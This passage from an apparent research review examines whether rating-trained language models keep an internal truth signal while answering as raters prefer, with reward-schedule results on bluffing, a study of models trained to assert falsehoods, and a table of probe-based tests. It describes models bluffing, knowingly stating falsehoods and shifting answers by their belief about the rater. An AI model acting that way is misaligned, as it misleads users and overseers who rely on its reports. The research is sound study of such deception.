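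Their results also suggest that developers can influence whether a model learns to be honest or to bluff. On the harder puzzles, three runs that first trained with a large reward for honest answers stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut to just below the threshold. Runs that trained at that lower level from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered to 47% at most. But setting the reward too high backfired. When p × r / b was 3, so that an honest attempt initially earned three times as much reward on average as a bluff, two code models called roughly half of all correct programs buggy.

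Finding the truth intact after such training may not be wholly reassuring. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to assert false facts and measured how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of implanted false ones) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Models whose original belief survived were the most misaligned, and models in which the false fact had fully replaced the true one were the least misaligned. A model that states what it represents as false may also behave worse in other ways. This correlation was found in models deliberately trained to assert falsehoods, and nobody knows whether ratings have the same effect.

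### The five tests side by side

| Test | Optimistic reading predicts | Pessimistic reading predicts | What would spoil it | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe where the rater is right and score it where the rater is wrong | The probe still ranks answers by truth | The probe follows the rater, so it scores 0.5 or lower | The model does not know the answers, or the test questions differ in length or difficulty | Nearly, by Roger and colleagues, with measurements in place of a rater. Easy-to-hard versions by Mallen and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues gave mixed results |
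| Change the model's belief about the rater and hold the facts fixed | The truth readout stays the same | The answer changes | The documents change the model's own belief, or the probe follows the rater | Only the answers, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, and by Højmark and colleagues |
| Track the labels, layer and probe-minus-margin lead across training and size | The costs stay low or fall | The costs rise during training on ratings, mostly where raters are wrong | Changes in prompt, type of question or length of the activation vector | In pieces, mainly across sizes of small models |
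| Find a signal for what the rater accepts, and change it | The truth readout stays accurate | The answer changes while the truth readout does not | The direction overlaps with truth or with agreement in general | On sycophancy towards users, with conflicting results |
| Compare models before and after training on ratings | A probe fitted beforehand still works | Answers drift towards the raters' mistakes and the gap widens | Skipping the stage where models imitate examples, or a probe that fails because its direction moved | Answers by Yang and colleagues, and both answers and a probe by Bottman and Oblomkov, with a program as the rater |
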